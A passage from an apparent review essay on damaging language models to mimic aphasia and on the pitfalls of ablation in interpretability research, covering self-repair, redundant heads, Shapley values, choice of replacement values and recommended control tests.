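The first half of this argument is valid, because one good counterexample can refute a claim about every language system. It also doesn't depend on the quirks of one model, since the average symptom profiles of damaged Llama, Gemma and OLMo models were very similar (cosine similarities between 0.91 and 0.97). However, the counterexample is weaker if the models use language poorly to begin with, and these small models often repeated themselves and drifted off topic before they were damaged.

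The second half needs more evidence. The models also differ from the patients in their training, their lack of speech and hearing, and the shape and severity of their lesions. Any of these could explain part of the mismatch. Arteries are a particular problem for the finding that symptoms cluster in people but hardly at all in models, because the clustering could reflect where the arteries run rather than how the brain organises language.

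To separate these explanations, researchers could use models large enough to write normally before the damage, and damage several parts together in combinations that imitate the spread of a stroke. They could also compare people and models only on written language. If the mismatch remained after these changes, the organisation of the human brain would be a much more convincing explanation.

Researchers also risk treating every result as a success. Fridriksson and colleagues propose that a match shows the model has captured something about how the brain organises language, and that a mismatch shows it is solving a different problem. Each reading is reasonable alone, but together they mean that no result can count against the method unless researchers say in advance which similarities they expect and what they would conclude if those did not appear.

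### Stronger controls

Most of the studies compare a damaged model with the intact model or with a randomly damaged one. These comparisons can show that the lesion had an effect, but not that the model explains patients' symptoms better than another model would. Researchers could test the same number of candidate lesions in Dell's naming model, a simple image classifier and LLaVA, then compare how well each model matches the patients. To predict how difficult individual pictures are to name, they should also test a formula based only on how common each word is, how long it is and how early people learn it. If adding LLaVA's results did not improve the formula's predictions, the damaged model would explain nothing about picture difficulty beyond those three properties.

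The correlation between different patients' errors would provide a useful upper limit for judging a model. A model that predicts a patient's errors with a correlation of 0.35 is doing well if one patient's errors predict another's at only 0.4, but not if they do so at 0.8.

Yang and colleagues used the model's behaviour on nine tenths of the pictures to learn how to predict patients' difficulty, then tested the predictions on the held-out pictures, where they correlated with the real values at 0.30. This guards well against fitting particular pictures, but the same patients supplied the answers for both sets. To test new patients, researchers would need to fix the lesion settings, or a rule for choosing them from a few of those patients' responses, before looking at the rest of their answers.

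Predicting recovery would be even harder. Yang and colleagues tried a version of this with 68 patients who had taken the naming test at least four times. If noise in the model represents the severity of impairment, patients who improve should match progressively less noisy models. The correlation between patients' improvement and the change in noise was in the expected direction but weak (−0.22) and not statistically significant. The researchers point out that most patients improved only slightly during the study, which would make any relationship hard to detect.

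Researchers could make better use of the same patients' data. Some patients received a therapy that works on the sounds of words and others received one that works on meaning, but the analysis combined the two groups. Before looking at the outcomes, researchers could use a damaged model and each patient's first test to predict which therapy would help that patient more. These predictions would need to be more accurate than predictions made from the patients' error profiles alone, without a model. If they were, damaged models would be useful to clinicians even if the mechanism remained unknown.

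Claims that two deficits are separate need a different check, because two lesion maps can look quite different by chance even when the same damage causes both deficits. Yeaton and colleagues used predictive validity comparison, which tests whether two separate lesion maps predict the deficits better than one shared map does. Roll and colleagues' thousands of lesions would suit this test well, with layer and matrix type in place of brain location. Repeating it in models trained from different starting weights would show whether the result holds for more than one model.

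To show that a model and the brain share a mechanism, researchers would have to link specific parts of the model to specific parts of the brain. They could find the set of units that best predicts activity in the frontal language areas of healthy people, and another set that best predicts activity in the language areas further back. They would then ablate each set and count the two kinds of grammatical error that Yeaton and colleagues link to damage in those areas. If each ablation produced the expected kind of error, and ablating other equally important units did not, the resemblance would be hard to explain by general difficulty or by a chance match found during the search.

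## Experiments on ablation itself and their lessons for interpretability

Linking a part of a model to a part of the brain makes sense only if ablation correctly identifies what the model's part does. This is hard to check in a language model because nobody knows in advance what each part does, so some researchers have tried ablation on systems that people understand completely or that are small enough to test exhaustively.

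### A microprocessor with damaged transistors

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Its 3,510 transistors act as tiny electrical switches. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced its connections and built a simulation accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip could still draw each game's first frame.

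Damaging any one of 1,565 transistors in the chip made no difference, and damaging any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. A further 200 each stopped two games when damaged, and 186 stopped only one. From those 186, someone who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that some transistors are specialized for Donkey Kong.

Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that any program can use. A lesion may have stopped only Donkey Kong because no other game needed the damaged operation before its first frame. If the researchers had tested more games, or run them for longer, many of the 186 transistors would probably no longer have seemed specific to one game.

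The lesions correctly showed which transistors each game needed to start. The mistake is to infer that a transistor is specific to a game just because the game needs it. An interpretability researcher can make the same mistake by calling an attention head a grammar head because ablating it lowers scores on a grammar test.

A few years earlier, Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) imagined a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer. She finds that the damage in those with a faulty display overlaps at the video card. Her conclusion that the display needs the video card is right, because the card is a separate part with one main job, but it doesn't explain how the card produces a picture. Jonas and Kording similarly accept that damaging a whole graphics chip might reveal a rough division of labour, but they don't count this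 as understanding.

One reply is that chips are unusually bad subjects for lesions. NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that a damaged chip either crashes or runs, whereas losing some neurons often changes behaviour only slightly. In one experiment it describes, researchers destroyed small groups of neurons in young zebrafish. Some fish swam less vigorously, as expected, but fish that lost cells in an area thought to be important for swimming swam more often. Such graded changes provide more information than whether a game starts on a damaged chip.

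NeuWrite West also suggests stimulating small circuits instead of destroying them. If researchers could set a circuit's inputs and record its outputs, they could work out, for example, that it adds numbers. They would need to know where the circuit begins and ends, which nobody yet knows for most of the brain. In a language model, researchers can set any value, but they still have to decide which units belong to the same circuit.

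Jonas and Kording think that lesioning the chip would have revealed more if they had controlled exactly what it was computing, for example by making it repeat a single arithmetic operation. Researchers can get closer to that level of control with a language model than with a person. A short prompt such as "132 − 129 =" requires fewer abilities than telling the story of Cinderella, so a failure on it is easier to interpret.

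### When other parts make up for the loss

After a stroke, undamaged parts of the brain may take over some of the lost functions. Healthy regions far from the damage may also work less well for a time, an effect called diaschisis. A patient's symptoms therefore reflect the brain's response to the damage as well as the damage itself.

It is hard to predict which brain region will take over for a damaged one. Kaiser (2020), in *Functional compensation after lesions*, proposed that it should be a region with similar incoming and outgoing connections, and tested the idea on data from kittens that had lost their visual cortex. Comparing areas by their position in the whole network predicted the compensating area better than comparing only their direct connections.

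A language model cannot relearn during an ablation experiment, so any compensation must come from self-repair, an immediate change in what its other parts contribute. Researchers saw this in GPT-2 Small using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Certain attention heads help the model answer "Mary", and when the researchers ablated those heads, backup heads took over part of their function. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between layers of a larger model and named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

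Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair for individual heads. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, a 2025 study of fine-tuning, gives their measure as

change in the answer's lead ≈ −(head's direct effect) + self-repair

The lead is the difference between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. If a head directly adds 6 points to the lead but ablating it lowers the lead by only 3, self-repair has made up the other 3.

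Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was noisy and probably had no single cause. They attributed part of it to the model's rescaling of its residual stream, which gives the remaining contributions more weight when one is removed, and part to neurons that normally counteract an attention head's output but do so less once the head is removed.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair does have a single explanation. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons were responsible for more than half of the effect that separated the right verdict from the wrong one. Instead of deleting these core neurons, the researchers changed their signal gradually. A "dose" of 1 leaves the signal as it is, 0 puts it halfway between its values for the true and false versions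 of the statement, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite version. They then measured how much later units contributed to the right verdict:

contribution = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is the unit's contribution when the dose is 0, and γ is the effect of the core signal on that contribution. Suppose a unit has an own value of 1 and a γ of −3. In the intact model it contributes −2, so it works against the right verdict. When the dose falls to 0, it contributes 1. A researcher who had only deleted the signal would record a rise of 3 and might think a backup had switched on, even though the unit was following the same rule as before.

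Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 units that the core neurons could influence and found a reliable γ in 68 of them. The γ was negative in 52 of these, as in the example, and they call such units counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses with a typical error of 9 per cent of the unit's range. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked. They could also partly predict how strongly a unit responded from how well its input weights matched the core neuron's output, much as Kaiser used connections to predict which brain area would compensate.

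This is good evidence that much of what looks like a reaction to ablation is already present in the intact model, but weaker evidence that all self-repair works this way. The experiments on the four models used one task with a one-word answer, and the researchers chose units that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The straight-line relationship holds only for doses between 1 and −1, and many ordinary ablations fall outside that range. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test followed the rule.

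The effect of ablating a part is not a reliable measure of what the part contributes, and it can change with further training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* reports that self-repair of one head increased steadily during fine-tuning until it changed abruptly. Researchers who ablated that head only before and after fine-tuning might have thought it had become less important, when the rest of the model had become better at compensating for its loss.

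Researchers can block some of the ways a model compensates for an ablated head. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes running each text through the model twice. The first run records the intact model's attention weights, and the second reuses them while a head is ablated, so later heads cannot redirect their attention in response. The results were similar to those of ordinary zero ablation, which suggests that redirected attention mattered little in that study, though later feed-forward layers could still have compensated.

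### Two heads that do the same job

When a model compensates for an ablation, its remaining parts change what they contribute. Redundancy is simpler, because two parts do the same job all along and either is enough. Suppose a model answers 95 per cent of questions correctly, 94 per cent without head A, 94 per cent without head B, and 40 per cent without both. Ablating one head at a time would suggest that neither matters. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* notes the same problem in genetics, where disabling one gene often has little effect because the organism has a duplicate or another pathway.

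The Shapley value, from game theory, divides credit for a model's score among its parts. Researchers remove all the parts they are studying, put them back one at a time in every possible order, and average how much each part adds to the score.

| Order of return | Added by head A | Added by head B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 94 − 40 = 54 | 95 − 94 = 1 |
| B, then A | 95 − 94 = 1 | 94 − 40 = 54 |
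| Average | 27.5 | 27.5 |

The two values add up to 55 points, the pair's total contribution. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares this to an orchestra. Each string player has a fairly small Shapley value because the others can cover for one who is missing, but the values for the whole string section may have a large sum.

The Shapley value doesn't show how the parts work together. Suppose that head B needed head A's output, and that losing either one reduced the score to 40 per cent. Each head would still have a Shapley value of 27.5, although the heads would now depend on each other rather than act as backups. To tell these cases apart, researchers can subtract what each head adds on its own from what the pair adds together. A negative result indicates redundancy, as with the backups (55 − 54 − 54 = −53), and a positive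 one indicates that the heads depend on each other (55 − 0 − 0 = 55).

Redundancy also affects the search for circuits. With 40 per cent as the baseline, head A alone has a faithfulness of (94 − 40) / (95 − 40), or 0.98. A search for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 could therefore include A and leave out B, or the reverse. If the circuit for one grammar task includes A and the circuit for another includes B, the two will appear to overlap less than they should. This could account for some of the low overlap that Hanna and colleagues found, although nobody has measured how much.

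### A second lesion that undoes the first

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, took up the problem Jonas and Kording had raised, but used a network small enough to damage in many combinations. It had 19 neurons and had evolved through simulated selection to play Space Invaders. Its average score was 337, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. The researchers removed neurons and connections one at a time, then in groups to estimate Shapley values.

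The most harmful single lesion cut a connection through which one neuron inhibited itself. But removing the whole neuron, with all 11 of its connections, made almost no difference. The neuron produced the action "do nothing". Without its self-inhibition, another neuron's signal kept activating it, so the player stood still and scored badly. When the researchers also cut the connection that carried this signal, the network played normally again.

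Neurologists call this kind of reversal the Sprague effect, and first described it in cats. Fakhar and Hilgetag's network needs the self-inhibiting connection only when there is a signal from the other neuron to hold back. Someone who damaged the network one part at a time would conclude that this connection is essential for playing the game. They would also miss the role of the connection that carries the signal, because cutting it alone had no particular effect.

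A second measure based on single lesions did not reveal the problem. Fakhar and Hilgetag measured how much each lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activity. Lesions that changed these correlations more also tended to lower the score more, so the two measures seemed consistent, but neither matched the Shapley values. Two measures of the same lesions are not independent evidence about what a part does.

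Shapley values are impractical to calculate exactly for a large model because each extra part doubles the number of combinations. For the 1,600 attention heads of the larger Llama 2 model, the number of combinations has 482 digits. Even for their tiny network, Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orders of removal instead of calculating the values exactly.

A less obvious problem is that, on average, half of the other parts are missing when a part is restored. A language model that has lost half its heads may produce only gibberish, and the effect of restoring one head to such a model is weak evidence of that head's role in the intact model. Damaging pairs and small groups would take less computation and probably be more informative, as damaging several layers together was in Roll and colleagues' check on a larger model.

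### Values the model never normally sees

The result of an ablation also depends on which value replaces the ablated part's original one. Ahmad and colleagues' scale shows how much this choice can matter.

Suppose a unit's value is 9 for true statements and 7 for false ones. The table shows how much each kind of ablation changes that value.

| Replacement value | Dose for a true statement | Dose for a false statement |
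|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero ablation) | −8 | +8 |
| 8 (mean ablation) | 0 | 0 |
| 9 (resampled from a true statement) | +1 | −1 |
| 7 (resampled from a false statement) | −1 | +1 |

Mean ablation removes the difference between true and false, as intended. Zero ablation pushes true statements far past the normal value for false ones. With false statements, it makes the signal for "false" eight times stronger instead of removing it. Resampling either reverses the signal or leaves it unchanged, depending on which statement the replacement comes from. If a researcher reports only that the unit was "ablated", readers can't tell which of these very different experiments the researcher ran.

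In practice, the values for the true and false versions vary from one pair of statements to another, so the dose varies too. When a pair's two values are close together, even a small shift in the replacement value is a large dose. Mean ablation is therefore neutral on average but not for every pair.

Zero ablation can be milder than other methods. In Han and colleagues' experiments, it did much less harm than swapping in values from an alternative question, which push the model toward a wrong answer.

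Li and Janson (2024) proposed optimal ablation to separate the effect of losing information from the disruption that an unfamiliar value causes. The method replaces a part's output with the constant that least harms the model's performance. Because the constant is the same for every input, it carries no information about the input.

For example, suppose accuracy falls by 30 points with zero ablation, 12 with mean ablation and 4 with the best constant. At least 26 of the 30 points then come from the disruptive effect of setting the part to zero, and at most 4 from the loss of information. This makes optimal ablation a better measure of how much the model relies on a part's information. But researchers have to search for the best constant, which may differ between tasks, and a part with a backup will still appear unimportant.

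These methods replace a part's output, whereas many of the aphasia studies damaged weights. Hanna and colleagues know of no equivalent of resample ablation for weights, which do not vary between inputs. A researcher who adds noise to weights therefore cannot restrict the damage to values the model would normally have. The best available check may be to damage the same weights in several ways and trust only the symptoms that appear every time.

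### A few units that everything depends on

An ability can depend on a part that does nothing specific to that ability. Damage to the brainstem, for example, can leave a person in a coma and unable to speak, but neurologists don't conclude that the brainstem is where language happens. The 1,560 transistors that stopped every game when disabled are a similar case.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* describes work by Qin and colleagues (2026), who removed a few critical neurons and found that the model's output collapsed into repetitive noise. Yet the same study notes that researchers can often remove most of a model's attention heads with little loss. The number of units removed is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a lesion will do.

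As in the dispute over the language localizer, a set of units chosen for one ability may include a critical neuron that a random set of the same size would usually miss. If ablating that set makes the model collapse, a scoring method with no category for machine failures may classify the collapse as a disorder.

A more useful check is to hold the critical neuron at its average value. Suppose a neuron's value is always close to 1,000. Setting it to zero might ruin the model, while fixing it at 1,000 would make almost no difference. The neuron would then be supplying a constant that later layers need rather than information about the sentence. If the model fails even with the best constant, the neuron's information matters, and researchers can test other abilities to see whether it matters specifically for language.

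The core neurons that Ahmad and colleagues studied pass the first part of this check. The researchers gave these neurons values from a matching statement, which are normal for the model, and still reversed much of the effect on the verdict. This shows that the neurons carry information relevant to judging true and false statements, but not that they do nothing else.

### Rules for convincing ablations

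Researchers can guard against most of these mistakes with a few additional tests.

| Test | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Make random lesions of the same size | Any damage of that size would have the same effect |
| Test an ability that should survive | The part is needed for everything |
| Vary the amount of damage, and damage parts together | A backup is hiding the part's role |
| Put parts back, or keep only the chosen parts | The lesion includes parts that don't matter |
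| Use new prompts | The effect is specific to the prompts used to find the lesion |

The first test is already common in lesion studies of language models, but researchers often match only the number of units. It is better to match the layer as well, since early and late damage have different effects. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) did this in a study of how small models learn to use context to interpret ambiguous words. The target heads were all in layer 3 of a small Pythia model, and they increasingly attended to the word that settled the meaning as the model improved. The control heads were in the same layer, but their attention to that word had not increased in this way. The study also ablated the target heads separately and in combination. Where extreme values are a concern, the control units should have similarly large values.

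Researchers less often test an ability that the ablation should leave intact. Such tests undermined the localizers that Jamaa and colleagues examined, and provided the main evidence that Honarmand and colleagues' reading lesion was selective.

Many studies vary the severity of the damage, which can reveal a threshold beyond which the model collapses. Many also remove groups of units at once, but they seldom compare the effect of removing the group with the effects of removing each unit alone. This comparison reveals which units back each other up or work together. Testing every pair of heads in the larger Llama 2 model would take about 1.3 million ablations, so researchers would need to choose likely pairs, perhaps by using the weights to predict which heads interact.

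Putting parts back is standard in research on circuits, and the CLAMP search also included a step that did this. Hanna and colleagues distinguish between necessary parts, which the model fails without, and sufficient parts, which can do the task when researchers ablate everything else. In the example with two redundant heads, each head is almost sufficient but neither is necessary, so testing only one of these properties would give an incomplete account.

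Testing a lesion on new prompts matters most when researchers chose it by looking at the model's output. The CLAMP lesions almost never produced the intended type of aphasia on new prompts. A search that keeps the most patient-like answer to one prompt lacks this test, whereas studies that select units with one set of stimuli and test them on a separate benchmark already include it, at least in part.

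Passing all five tests would show that a part has a selective and repeatable effect on an ability, but not what the part computes. Fakhar and Hilgetag used lesions to locate the neurons involved when their network froze, but they found out why it froze only by examining those neurons' activity. Ablation in language models is probably also best used to find which parts to examine.

### Patients as an outside standard

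Fridriksson and colleagues propose a different safeguard, which is to check claims about a model's parts against an outside standard. They argue that interpretability researchers lack one, since they judge those parts by internal measures or by benchmarks that weren't designed to isolate language. For example, some models keep their scores on a broad multiple-choice exam after losing 40 per cent of their layers. Fridriksson and colleagues say that, without an outside standard, researchers cannot tell whether those layers contribute nothing to understanding language or the exam doesn't measure it.

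One proposal is to test interpretability claims against human lesion data, because the brain is the one system known to produce and understand language in the full sense. For example, if a study suggests that a model's middle layers represent meaning, researchers could add noise to those layers and give the model an aphasia test. The claim would gain support if the model made semantic errors and equations built from patients' data linked those errors to the brain's meaning pathway. If the errors didn't correspond to a coherent pattern of brain damage, researchers should doubt the claim.

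A clinical test can provide more detail than a single accuracy score because it sorts errors into categories, which clinicians have spent decades refining. In LLaVA, for example, semantic errors were most common after damage to roughly layers 8 to 20, which is some evidence that those layers affect the choice between related words.

The evidence about the model's middle layers comes entirely from counting semantic errors. Mapping errors to brain regions adds nothing to it, because the equations predict the same brain damage for the same mixture of errors, whatever produced them.

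Drawing conclusions from a mismatch with human deficits is also risky. Fridriksson and colleagues write that a component whose damage produces no human-like deficit "does not implement language processing as it occurs in biological systems". But strong noise could cause a mismatch by giving a layer values it never has in normal use, and a backup may hide the effect of damaging a part that is vital for language. The method could also wrongly reject a component that represents the sounds of words, because LLaVA produces text and may not show sound errors in a form the test can detect.

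The suggestion for making models smaller has a similar weakness. Fridriksson and colleagues say that layers may be candidates for removal if damaging them causes few deficits and the predicted lesions don't match patients' lesions. But a layer could meet both conditions on a picture-naming test and still be needed for arithmetic or computer code. It would be safer to test everything the smaller model is supposed to do.

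The human standard is less settled than the proposal implies. Fridriksson and colleagues cite studies that account for more than 60 per cent of the variation in aphasia severity from the location of the damage. But Gibson and colleagues explained severity about as well with lesion size alone as with location, and the layout of the arteries biases lesion maps. A mismatch between a model and a lesion map could therefore come from an error in the map.

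Human data are better used to suggest hypotheses and tests. If patients can lose knowledge of word meanings while keeping their grammar, researchers have a good reason to look for the same separation in a model. They then need evidence from the model to establish it, including tests of which abilities survive ablation. Finding the separation would be interesting, but its absence wouldn't mean that the ablation method had failed.

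To find out whether a method works, researchers need to try it on a system where they already know the answer. Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on a microprocessor before using them on the brain. Yang and colleagues added noise to a known layer of LLaVA and tested whether a second network could identify the layer from the errors. Dell's naming model would be another good test case, because its designers know exactly where it chooses words and where it chooses sounds. One team could damage the model, and another team that doesn't know the design could try to work out its two steps from the results.
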